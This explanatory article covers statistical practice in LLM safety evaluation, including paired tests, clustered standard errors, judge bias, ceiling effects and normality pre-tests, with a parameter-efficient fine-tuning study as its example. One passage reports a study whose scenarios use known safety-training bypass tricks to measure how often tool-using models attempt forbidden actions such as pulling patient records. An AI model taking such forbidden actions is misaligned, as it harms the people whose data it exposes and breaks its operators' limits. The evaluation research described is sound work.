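# Statistical Practice in LLM Safety Evaluation: Rank-Based Tests, Multiple Comparisons and the Number of Training Runs

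## What a safety evaluation compares, and an example study

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes help with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or repeat social stereotypes. A safety evaluation measures how often they do so. The evaluator sends a model a fixed set of prompts, a judge (a person or another model) labels each response, and a formula turns the labels into a score. People mostly use these scores to compare different models, the same model before and after further training, or several training methods. Two scores are almost never equal, so the evaluator has to use statistics to decide whether a gap would remain if the whole exercise were repeated.

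The simplest score is the share of safe responses, the percentage of harmful requests that the model declined or answered without giving real help. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so a careful evaluator also reports the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts, and Opus 5 refused 0.09%.

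The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures bias with multiple-choice questions such as "Who is bad at math?" about a boy and a girl, with "unknown" as a third option. Among the answers that name one of the two, the evaluator finds the share that fits the stereotype, doubles it and subtracts one. If 60 of 100 such answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.2. Scores range from −1 to +1, and zero means the answers lean neither toward the stereotype nor against it. When the question gives too little information to answer, "unknown" is correct, and the evaluator also multiplies the score by the model's error rate. A model that nearly always answers "unknown" to these questions therefore scores close to zero.

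All these scores have a minimum and a maximum. Good models cluster near the maximum for safe responses and near the minimum for refusals of harmless prompts, while an unbiased model scores zero, the middle of the bias scale.

Safety evaluations are usually used to judge whether one model is safer than another, but the size of the difference between their scores is not enough to decide this. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 on harmful requests, and Anthropic treats that gap as real, attributing most of it to prompts about illegal substances. On longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 84% (± 6%) and the earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored 89% (± 5%). This gap is about three times as large, but Anthropic treats it as possible noise, describing the results as "within the margin of error".

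### The terms a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 100 harmful prompts to models A and B. The models are either both safe or both unsafe on 90 of the prompts. Of the other ten, only A is safe on nine and only B is safe on one.

The responses in this design are *paired*, meaning that each response from A has a counterpart from B on the same prompt. Some prompts are harder than others, but pairing removes that variation from the comparison because both models get the same prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models in this way on 1,445 prompts. It uses McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models' results differ. The paper's stated reason is that the paired test is more powerful than one that treats the two success rates as independent.

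The *null hypothesis* is the assumption of no difference, which here means that when A and B disagree, either is equally likely to be the safe one, as with a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as one-sided as the one observed. For a 9–1 split, p = 0.021, because 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses split 9–1 or 10–0 in either direction. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two models are equally safe. A result is significant if its p-value is below the *significance level*, a threshold that the evaluator fixes beforehand, usually at 0.05. At that level, a 9–1 split is significant, but an 8–2 split, with p = 0.11, is not.

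A test can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a significant result when there is no real difference. An evaluator may get one even when comparing a model with an unchanged copy of itself, because a model's responses vary from one attempt to the next. Using a significance level of 0.05 limits the probability of a false positive to at most 5%. A *false negative* is a failure to detect a real difference. For example, a developer might release a model that fine-tuning has made less safe because the test returned p = 0.2. In safety work, a false negative can easily be the more harmful mistake.

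*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose that, across all prompts where the models disagree, A is the safe one 80% of the time. The coin-toss test then reaches significance 38% of the time with ten such prompts and 94% of the time with 30. A small evaluation that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have had little chance of detecting a real one.

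The *effect size* is the size of the difference. In the example, A gives eight more safe responses per 100 prompts, an effect of eight percentage points. A p-value depends on both the effect size and the amount of data, so with enough prompts a difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. Many papers also report standardised effect sizes, which have no units, so readers can compare effects measured on different scales, such as a safety score in points and a bias score.

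A *confidence interval* gives a range for the true value rather than a yes-or-no answer. If a model responds safely to 300 of 330 prompts, its score is 90.9%, and the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 94%. The 95% means that if the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A "±" needs a label because some authors use it for a 95% interval and others for one standard error, which is about half as wide.

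Some evaluators report nearly all of this. *Think Before You Code* (2026) tests a prompting strategy for safer computer code on six models. It reports paired differences with 95% intervals, effect sizes, and p-values corrected for the number of tests. It counts a comparison as significant only when the corrected p-value is below 0.05 and the interval excludes zero, and 258 of the 288 comparisons meet both conditions.

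### How often evaluators test their comparisons

Most benchmark papers do much less statistical analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or substantially changed an old one. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed the set by keyword, automatic screening and manual checks. Twenty-nine experts then coded the remaining papers. About 71 of the 445 papers (16.0%) "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

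The wording matters because a paper that reported error bars but ran no statistical test still counts towards the 16%. The share of papers that ran a test could therefore be lower, although Bean and colleagues later shorten the phrase to "any statistical testing". The figure is also less precise than its decimal place suggests, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across the questionnaire as a whole.

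Alignment benchmarks, the group closest to safety, make up 8.1% of that sample. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures, and that benchmarks typically report this proportion as a single number without a confidence interval. Of the benchmarks, 94% acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer.

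*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says of the 16% figure that many comparisons lack the analysis needed for a strong claim, but that this does not make every gap noise. A 40-point gap on a thousand prompts hardly needs a test. With a gap of two or five points, a reader given only the two percentages cannot tell whether the difference is noise.

Suitable statistical methods already exist. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) showed how to quantify the precision of an evaluation score and how to test for a difference between two models. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, written for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes adoption since then as uneven. In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also warn that some ways of computing benchmark results yield invalid estimates of uncertainty.

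### The example study: design

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) are among the minority of researchers who run statistical tests. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, they ran a great many and published the tables, so the study is a good one to examine in detail. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless. Taraghi and colleagues asked whether parameter-efficient methods do the same. To save compute, these methods freeze the model's original weights and train only a small number of additional ones.

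They chose four such methods, largely by how often people use them on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models:

- LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights.
- IA³ learns vectors that scale signals inside the model up or down.
- Prompt-Tuning places learned "virtual tokens", which stand in for words, in front of every input.
- P-Tuning extends Prompt-Tuning with a learned soft template for the prompt.

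The study classes LoRA and IA³ as adapter-based and the other two methods as prompt-based. It applied each method to four models already trained to follow instructions: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma. Each has seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, but the statistical questions do not depend on model size.

Each pairing of model and method had up to six training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Both datasets contain ordinary, cleaned conversations.

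| Recipe | Training | Dataset | Learning rate | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 1 |
| 2 | SFT | UltraChat | 0.00002 | 1 |
| 3 | SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| 4 | SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |
| 5 | DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| 6 | DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |

Technical problems prevented the use of DPO on Gemma, so it was fine-tuned with only the first four recipes. A *setting* is one combination of base model, method and recipe. The other three base models, each with four methods and six recipes, make 72 settings, and Gemma adds 16, for a total of 88. Each setting has three *training runs*. A training run is one complete fine-tuning under its own *random seed*, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the data. That makes 264 models, of which 235 entered the analysis after some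 runs were excluded. The current version of the paper adds 96 models fine-tuned on programming tasks.

To measure safety, Taraghi and colleagues sent each model the 330 harmful requests of the HEx-PHI benchmark, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. They collected one response per prompt, with almost no randomness in text generation. LLaMA-Guard 2, a content-classification model, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the safety score is the percentage labelled safe. Changing one label therefore moves the total score by 0.3 percentage points and a category score by 3.3.

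Automatic judges make mistakes, so GPT-4.1 relabelled 19,800 responses as a check on the first judge. The two judges agreed on 86% to 93% of the responses, depending on the method, and ranked the methods in the same order.

To measure fairness, the authors used BBQ-Lite, a smaller version of BBQ, which had 15,876 questions in nine categories after they removed faulty items. They recorded the model's accuracy and bias score, both with and without the context needed to answer.

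They then averaged the remaining runs of each setting and subtracted the base model's score, so every result is a change from that score. Llama began at 93.94% safe, Gemma at 92.12% and Qwen at 83.94%, while Mistral, which its developer released without safety-specific tuning, began at 55.15%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, Llama could gain only about six points, while Mistral could gain almost 45.

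### The example study: findings and limits

Across all settings, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, or eight to nine responses out of 330, which was not a significant change. The adapter-based methods tended to raise safety and the prompt-based methods tended to lower it, so these changes partly offset each other in the average. In direct comparisons, IA³ was significantly safer than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA was significantly safer than P-Tuning. The difference between LoRA and Prompt-Tuning was not significant. Safety varied least with IA³, which had a standard deviation of 3.08 points, compared with 10.88 for P-Tuning.

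On the overall score, IA³ was the only adapter-based technique with a statistically significant safety gain over the base models. LoRA's gain narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0587), although the paper's summary describes the gains from adapter-based techniques as significant. The base model also mattered, and Gemma was the only one to show a significant average decline. The recipe made little consistent difference.

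In a follow-up check by Taraghi and colleagues, the safety results depended on the number of virtual tokens. Under recipe 3, P-Tuning lost 15.3 points of safety on average with 20 tokens, the number used in the main experiments, but gained 2.3 points with 50 tokens and 2.6 with 100. Prompt-Tuning's loss grew from 6.3 points at 20 tokens to 13.2 at 100. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that such choices change the size of the shifts but not the broad pattern. That seems right for fairness, where P-Tuning lowered accuracy at every length. The claim looks too strong for P-Tuning's effect on safety, which changed from a loss to a gain.

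Overall accuracy on the fairness questions fell after fine-tuning, most of all when a question lacked enough context. IA³ showed no significant decline on any overall fairness measure, and no method consistently reduced bias. The models trained on programming also became less safe than their base models, but their safety did not differ significantly from that of matched models trained on conversation.

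Taraghi and colleagues name three limits on their statistical conclusions, and the following sections test each in turn. The first is that no metric passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The authors therefore used rank-based tests throughout. These tests use the order of the observations or differences and do not assume normality, but the authors warn that they have less power and therefore a higher risk of false negatives.

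They also made many comparisons. Comparing four methods alone takes six pairwise tests, and they adjusted such tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For six pairs, this lowers the significance level from 0.05 to about 0.008. They concede that the chance of at least one false positive may still be too high, because the study repeats its tests over many outcomes.

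The last limitation is that the results are averages of three training runs. An average varies less than the score from a single run, but it can hide a run that went badly wrong. For example, scores of 80, 80 and 80 have the same mean as 95, 95 and 50. The authors say that more runs with different random seeds would strengthen their conclusions.

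## Deciding what counts as one observation

An analyst who averages three training runs has already chosen a *unit of analysis*, which is what counts as one independent observation, before choosing a test. Observations are independent if knowing the error in one doesn't help predict the error in another. Taraghi and colleagues trained up to three models per setting and sent each model 330 prompts. A setting with three models can be counted as 990 labelled responses, 330 prompts, three training runs or a single average. If the analyst counts the wrong unit, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) will be wrong, and changing the test won't fix it.

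### Where the variation comes from

A safety score could have come out differently for at least five reasons:

- **Prompts.** Another set of 330 harmful requests would contain more hard ones, or fewer.
- **Responses.** A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time.
- **The judge.** A different judge may label the same response differently, and so may the same judge on a second reading.
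- **Training runs.** Fine-tuning again under a new random seed produces different weights.
- **Base models.** A method that leaves Llama's safety intact may damage Mistral's.

The example study has 330 prompts, one response to each, one main judge, three training runs per setting and four base models. The claim determines which of these numbers is the sample size.

| Claim | Unit of analysis | Number in the example study |
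|---|---|---|
| This fine-tuned model is safer than that one | Prompt | 330 |
| This method, with this recipe, makes Llama safer | Training run | 3 |
| This method makes models in general safer | Base model | 4 |

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 belongs in the top row because it concerns two finished models, and customers don't need to know how a retrained Fable 5.1 would have scored. A claim about LoRA is different because the next person to use LoRA will train a model with new weights. For a claim about models in general, even a hundred training runs on Llama count as one observation.

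The top row assumes, as Miller does, that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions that nobody has written down. The HEx-PHI prompts were not drawn this way. Their compilers gathered some from earlier datasets and generated others with language models, to fill a fixed list of prohibited uses. The standard error over prompts therefore describes, at best, how much the score might differ on another set put together in the same way. Someone who cares only about these 330 prompts can ignore that source of error, but few readers of a safety score have such a narrow interest.

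Taraghi and colleagues averaged the runs of each setting before testing, and compared only settings that matched in everything except the factor under study. This avoids the crudest error, counting each response as a separate observation. But the settings are still not fully independent, because the 22 settings for IA³ come from only four base models. Six recipes applied to Llama, for example, share the same starting weights, so their results are likely to be correlated. The tests therefore support claims about these four models much better than claims about other models.

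### How 990 responses become too many

Suppose the three training runs of one setting give 309, 297 and 285 safe responses out of 330, for a total of 891 out of 990, or 90%. The usual standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* observations is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 990, this is 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. A single run at 90% would have a standard error of 1.65 points. Pooling the runs appears to divide the standard error by √3, as if the evaluator had written 660 new prompts.

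All three models were tested on the same prompts. If a request about tax fraud gets past one of them, it will probably get past the other two, because all three started from the same weights and trained on the same data. In the extreme case where all three always respond alike, the second and third runs add no information about prompts, and the standard error should have stayed at 1.65.

Real data fall somewhere in between, and the *clustered standard error* finds out where. Miller brought it into language-model evaluation from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related scores, here the three labels for one prompt:

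$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is a single score and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of all *n* scores. The inner sum adds up the deviations from that mean in cluster *c*, and the total is then squared. If scores within clusters are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel in the sum, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, their deviations don't cancel, and each cluster counts as one observation.

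Suppose 270 prompts got a safe response from all three models, 36 from two, nine from one and 15 from none, which again makes 891 safe responses. The clustered standard error is then about 1.35 percentage points, 40% larger than the pooled figure. An easier way to get the same answer is to average the three labels for each prompt, then compute an ordinary standard error over the 330 averages.

Even the standard error of 1.35 points applies only to a claim about these three models. For a claim about the training method, there are only three observations, 93.6%, 90.0% and 86.4%. Their standard deviation is 3.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 2.1. With so few values, a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 81% to 99%. This interval is 18 points wide, while the pooled interval from the same 990 labels was less than four.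 It also treats the 330 prompts as fixed, so a claim that extends to new prompts is even less certain.

Data can be clustered even without repeated runs. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large, so the correction is sometimes trivial, but you can't tell without computing it. BBQ, the fairness benchmark in the example study, also needs this correction because each question comes in eight variants, so its 15,876 items form only about 2,000 groups.

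### Comparing two models on the same prompts

For a comparison, Miller recommends working with the difference on each prompt. If $d_i$ is model A's score on prompt *i* minus model B's, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, then

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

In the earlier example of 100 prompts, only A is safe on nine and only B is safe on one. Suppose both are safe on another 80 and both unsafe on the last ten, so that A scores 89% and B 81%. The paired standard error is 3.1 points, and the 95% interval for the eight-point difference runs from 2 to 14. An analyst who knew only the two percentages would have to combine their separate standard errors, √(*SE*<sub>A</sub>² + *SE*<sub>B</sub>²), which gives 5.0 points and an interval from −2 to 18. Pairing requires no additional responses here, and only the paired interval excludes zero.

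For clustered data, $d_i-\bar{d}$ replaces $s_i-\bar{s}$ in the clustered formula. An evaluator with several responses or runs per prompt can use this version, with the prompt as the cluster, to support a claim about the particular models being evaluated.

### Pooled repeats in a published study

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often models that can operate software tools attempt a forbidden action, such as pulling patient records. They wrote seven scenarios for each of six professional domains, most of them based on known tricks for getting round safety training, and worded each scenario in two ways, which gave 84 prompts. They ran every prompt on six models under each of three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use.

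They sent each prompt three times and pooled the responses, for about 252 observations per model and system prompt. They call the repeats "runs", but all three come from the same weights, so they are not separate training runs. They then compared the system prompts in pairs, using a test that assumes independent observations. Of the 18 comparisons across the six models, 16 stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction.

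Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the three repeats share model weights and scenario text, so they are positively correlated and the test's standard errors are too small. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen repeat of each prompt, about 84 per cell, and did this 100 times. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant, including all six between the neutral and the safety-stressing prompt. The three that did not had the smallest effects.

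This is a good check, and the main result easily passes it. But dropping two of every three responses discards some information, so a comparison might fail simply for lack of data. Averaging the three repeats per prompt would have kept that information without counting each prompt three times. Even 84 overstates the number of independent observations, because two wordings of one scenario are hardly independent, and neither are versions of the same trick in six domains.

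The percentages in the paper's main results need the check more than the comparisons do. These percentages also pool three conditions that differ in how software monitors or blocks the tool calls, so each cell has about 756 responses, or nine per prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time under the neutral prompt, with a stated 95% interval from 77% to 83%. If the nine responses to each prompt always agreed, the interval would run from about 71% to 89%, and the correct interval is between these two in width.

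### What repeated responses measure

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much repeated responses to the same prompt differ. The study sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds for text generation. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words. A judge model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

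The headline range includes prompts that moved from refusal to a hedged, partial answer, as well as those that flipped between refusal and compliance. The average over the four models was 24.9%. With only two labels, it falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusal. The range also combines results from different temperatures, whereas most benchmarks use one. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0.

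Some of the changes at temperature 0 come from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response under all five seeds, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama 3.1, this happened with one prompt in 643.

Label flips on individual prompts change the total score very little, because flips in opposite directions offset each other. If 66 of 330 prompts, a fifth of them, were labeled safe or unsafe by coin toss, the overall score would vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. That could obscure a two-point difference between models, but not a ten-point one. For a single category of 30 prompts with the same share of coin tosses, the standard deviation would be about four points.

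An evaluator can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two responses per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. Even unlimited responses would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature takes less compute, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at a low temperature. It changes the model's behaviour, and a model that gets a question right 60% of the time can start getting it right every time. Taraghi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, so their scores apply to the models at that temperature, and users may choose a different one.

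Larsen trained no models, so the 18–28% range can't be used to estimate how much two training runs would differ. All 20 responses to a prompt came from the same weights, and the seeds fixed only the random choices in generating text. Changing the training seed produces a different model, which might be more or less safe on every prompt at once. An evaluator who collects 20 responses per prompt from one fine-tuned model knows that model well but still has only one observation of the fine-tuning method.

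### One baseline behind many change scores

Taraghi and colleagues had only one set of scores for each base model, which they subtracted from the scores of every fine-tuned version. The changes for all 24 Mistral settings therefore depend on the same base scores. If chance or a few judging errors made Mistral's measured base score two points too high, all 24 changes would be two points too low. A test that treats these changes as independent observations may then show strong evidence of a decline, even if the shared error caused all of it.

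If the errors in *F* are independent of one another and of the error in *B*, the average of *m* changes has the variance

$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{m}+\text{Var}(B)$$

Adding settings shrinks only the first term. The errors in any two changes are also correlated, because both changes are measured against the same *B*. The correlation is 0.5 if *F* and *B* are equally noisy. Averaging three training runs makes *F* less noisy but doesn't change the noise in *B*, so the correlation rises to 0.75.

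How much an error in the base score matters depends on the comparison. When IA³ and P-Tuning start from the same base model, the difference between their changes is (*F*<sub>1</sub> − *B*) − (*F*<sub>2</sub> − *B*), and *B* cancels, so the error does not affect the study's main finding that IA³ is safer than the prompt-based methods. It does affect tests of whether a change differs from zero. The significant decline for Gemma, for example, covers 16 settings that all depend on one base score of 304 safe responses out of 330. In the comparison of Qwen with Gemma, every pair includes the errors of two base scores.

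The error in an overall base score is probably small here, because the responses are near-deterministic and both sides use the same prompts. It may not be small in the category results, because one wrong label on a base model's response shifts every change for that model in that category by 3.3 points. Sending the base model each prompt several times and checking its labels with particular care would reduce the error, and would take little work compared with fine-tuning 264 models.

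### Errors that more runs do not remove

Repetition averages out errors that vary from one repeat to the next. A judge that is too lenient towards one kind of response makes the same mistake in every run, so more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In a comparison, this bias largely cancels if the judge is equally lenient towards both sides, but it distorts the result if the judge favours one side.

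The example study shows how that can happen. Its second judge, GPT-4.1, labelled 3.3 percentage points more of the IA³ responses unsafe than LLaMA-Guard 2 did, but 1.6 points fewer of the P-Tuning responses. The gap in unsafe responses between the two methods was 16.3 points with one judge and 11.4 with the other, so both judges ranked the methods in the same order by a wide margin. Smaller differences are less reliable. Under the recipe used for this check, IA³ improved safety over the base models by an average of 0.98 points, which is less than the disagreement between the judges. GPT-4.1 did not relabel the base models' own responses, so it is unknown whether it would also find an improvement.

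Researchers usually defend an automatic judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested this defence by simulating scores with no true difference between conditions, adding various judge biases and running standard tests on the judge's scores. The tests on raw judge scores gave far more than the intended 5% of false positives. For ratings on a numeric scale, the risk was often highest when agreement with humans was 0.80 to 0.90, a range conventionally described as almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge's scores contain little random error, the test detects the judge's bias more easily.

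Most safety labels are binary, and for binary labels, higher agreement lowered the risk of a false positive but did not eliminate it. In one simulated case, about 37% of tests gave a false positive even though Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data from 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judge models agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66, and a rank-based test on the judges' scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for the same essays showed no clear difference (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

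*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's bias while keeping its large sample. People label a random subset of the responses, the judge labels all of them, and the analyst uses the subset to estimate the judge's bias. Suppose the judge labels 90% of 1,000 responses safe. On 100 further responses that humans also label, it marks five as safe that the humans call unsafe and one as unsafe that they call safe, so it overstates safety by four points. The corrected estimate is 86%, with a standard error of 2.6 points that includes the uncertainty of the correction. The judge's labels alone would give a standard error of 0.95 points, but around a biased estimate, and the 100 human labels alone would give one of about 3.5 points. Later versions of the method also give the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

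In the essay example, 30 human labels per topic were enough for the corrected test to find no significant difference (p = 0.31). When the essays for human labelling were randomly selected 300 times, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies the correction to nine common tests, including the signed-rank and Friedman tests that Taraghi and colleagues used. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, because the judge's bias may differ between conditions, and insists that the responses to be labelled are chosen at random. The package's main function cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs, so a study with three runs per setting would need some custom work. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any mistake that the raters share with the judge stays in the result.

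## Choosing a test when scores are not normally distributed

After fixing the unit of analysis, an evaluator has to choose a test. The best known is the t-test, which divides a mean difference by its standard error and assumes normally distributed data. Taraghi and colleagues ruled it out because none of their metrics looked normal. Safety scores have features that make a normal distribution unlikely, but these features don't always rule out a t-test. The rank-based tests that usually replace it also make assumptions, and they test a slightly different hypothesis.

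### Why safety scores are rarely normal

A normal distribution is symmetric, continuous and unbounded, but the distribution of safety scores usually has none of these properties. Llama scored 94 out of 100, so its score could rise by at most six points but fall by up to 94. Scores this close to the maximum have a long tail only on the low side.

Scores also move in steps of 3.33 points in a category of 30 prompts. Averaging three runs shrinks the steps to 1.11 points. Many settings end up with identical scores, and many changes are exactly zero.

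Another cause is that fine-tuning sometimes breaks a model. When a few models are broken and many are intact, the distribution of their scores has either two peaks or a very long tail. Taraghi and colleagues dropped ten training runs that produced invalid numbers and another 19 whose conversational quality had collapsed, by up to 85%. They set the cutoff for the 19 with Tukey's fences, a rule that flags values outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half.

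Removing the broken models makes the distribution tidier but narrows the claim to models that can still hold a conversation. Taraghi and colleagues concede that they may therefore underestimate the worst damage, though they doubt that anyone would use the broken models. The exclusions were very uneven: 13 of the 19 excluded models were Llama models trained with Prompt-Tuning. Two more models in that group had already failed, so at most three of its original 18 were left. The study therefore provides little evidence about Prompt-Tuning on Llama.

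Even among the intact models, the changes in safety don't follow a single normal distribution. Their standard deviation was 14.81 points for Mistral and 5.82 for Qwen. Pooling groups with such different spreads gives more extreme values than a normal distribution would, even if each group is normal on its own.

### A base score of 100 can only fall

Suppose a model has a 98% chance of responding safely to each prompt in a category. An evaluator sends it the 30 prompts twice, with no training in between. The model scores 100 on the first attempt 55% of the time. When it does, its second score can't be higher, is lower 45% of the time, and averages 98. If the evaluator had fine-tuned the model between attempts, this drop would have looked like damage from the fine-tuning. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones.

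In the example study, 11 of the 44 category scores of the base models were exactly 100. In Child Abuse Content, three base models scored 100 and Mistral scored 93.33, so the average could rise by less than two points. Taraghi and colleagues report that this category and Adult Content, both among the safest before fine-tuning, had the largest average drops. In the fairness results, the fairest categories also tended to deteriorate most. All four methods significantly changed the scores for Child Abuse Content, even LoRA and IA³, which tended to raise safety overall.

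A ceiling would produce this pattern, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The study generated text with almost no randomness, so repeated scores of an unchanged model would vary less than in the example above (although each new training run adds variation). Fraud and Deception also had one of the steepest drops, even though the base models averaged only 68 there. The category for hate, harassment and violence started slightly higher than Adult Content, at 92.5 against 91.7, but showed no significant overall change. Llama's score for Child Abuse Content started at 100 and did not change significantly either. Fine-tuning probably did real damage in some categories, but the ranking of categories by size of drop partly reflects their starting scores.

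Comparisons between methods are safer than comparisons with the base model, because two methods applied to the same base model have the same ceiling. IA³ scored significantly higher than P-Tuning on Child Abuse Content, and a ceiling alone can't create that gap, although it can shrink it. To check a decline from the base model, an evaluator can score the unchanged model several times and see how often its score drops by that much. Harder prompts also help, since they leave the base model room to improve.

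Bias scores have a similar problem at zero. The study measures changes in the absolute value of the bias. Qwen began with a bias of 0.03 on questions without enough context, so its score could improve by at most 0.03 but could worsen by much more.

### What a t-test needs

Suppose a developer switches from one fine-tuning method to another in eight matched settings, and the safety score changes by −6, −3, +1, −9, −4, +2, −12 and −5 points. A paired t-test uses only these differences. If $\bar{d}$ is their mean, *s* their standard deviation and *n* their number, then

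$$t=\frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The eight differences have a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so the standard error is 1.66 and *t* is −2.71. The p-value is about 0.030, and the 95% interval for the mean change is −8.4 to −0.6.

The p-value from a paired t-test is exact if the differences between paired scores come from a normal distribution. It is usually still a good approximation if the mean difference would be roughly normal over many repetitions of the study. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent observations is approximately normal whatever their distribution, as long as their variance is finite. The raw scores don't have to be normal. If two methods both have left-skewed scores because of the same ceiling, much of the skew can cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

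With few observations, though, one extreme value can strongly affect the result. If the change of −12 had been −40, the average decline would grow to eight points, but the p-value would rise from 0.030 to 0.14. The outlier would nearly triple the standard deviation, which would more than offset the larger mean.

### Why testing for normality first is a poor guide

Many researchers let the data choose the test. They run a Shapiro–Wilk test, then use a t-test if the data pass and a rank-based test if they don't. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic is

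$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ are the observations in ascending order and the weights $a_i$ come from the values one would expect in a sorted normal sample. *W* is close to 1 when the spacing of the observations matches a normal sample, and a low *W* gives a small p-value, which is evidence against normality.

With three training runs, the Shapiro-Wilk test is nearly useless. It rejects normality at the 0.05 level only if the middle score lies within 3% of the range from one end. It does not reject normality for scores of 95, 93 and 50 (p = 0.075), although one run has clearly collapsed. It rejects only 7% of samples of three from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, compared with 5% of samples from a normal distribution. When scores are coarse, the test can make the opposite mistake and reject normality because of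 a tie. Whenever exactly two of the three scores are equal, as with 93.3, 93.3 and 96.7, the p-value is zero.

With hundreds of observations, a normality test detects even trivial departures from normality, including the discrete steps in a percentage score. At that sample size, the mean is usually close to normally distributed, so the t-test works well. With few observations, non-normality could matter more, but the data tend to pass the normality test.

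Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated the two-stage procedure for two independent groups of 10 to 50 observations each. With 30 observations per group from the same exponential distribution, a t-test without a pre-test gave 4.7% false positives, close to the intended 5%. Among pairs of samples that both passed a Shapiro–Wilk test at the 0.05 level, the rate was 15.3%. An exponential sample looks normal only if it happens to lack its usual long tail, so the samples that pass are unrepresentative. Some researchers instead pool the deviations from each group's mean and test them once for normality. Among pairs that passed this pooled test, the rate was 61.1%.

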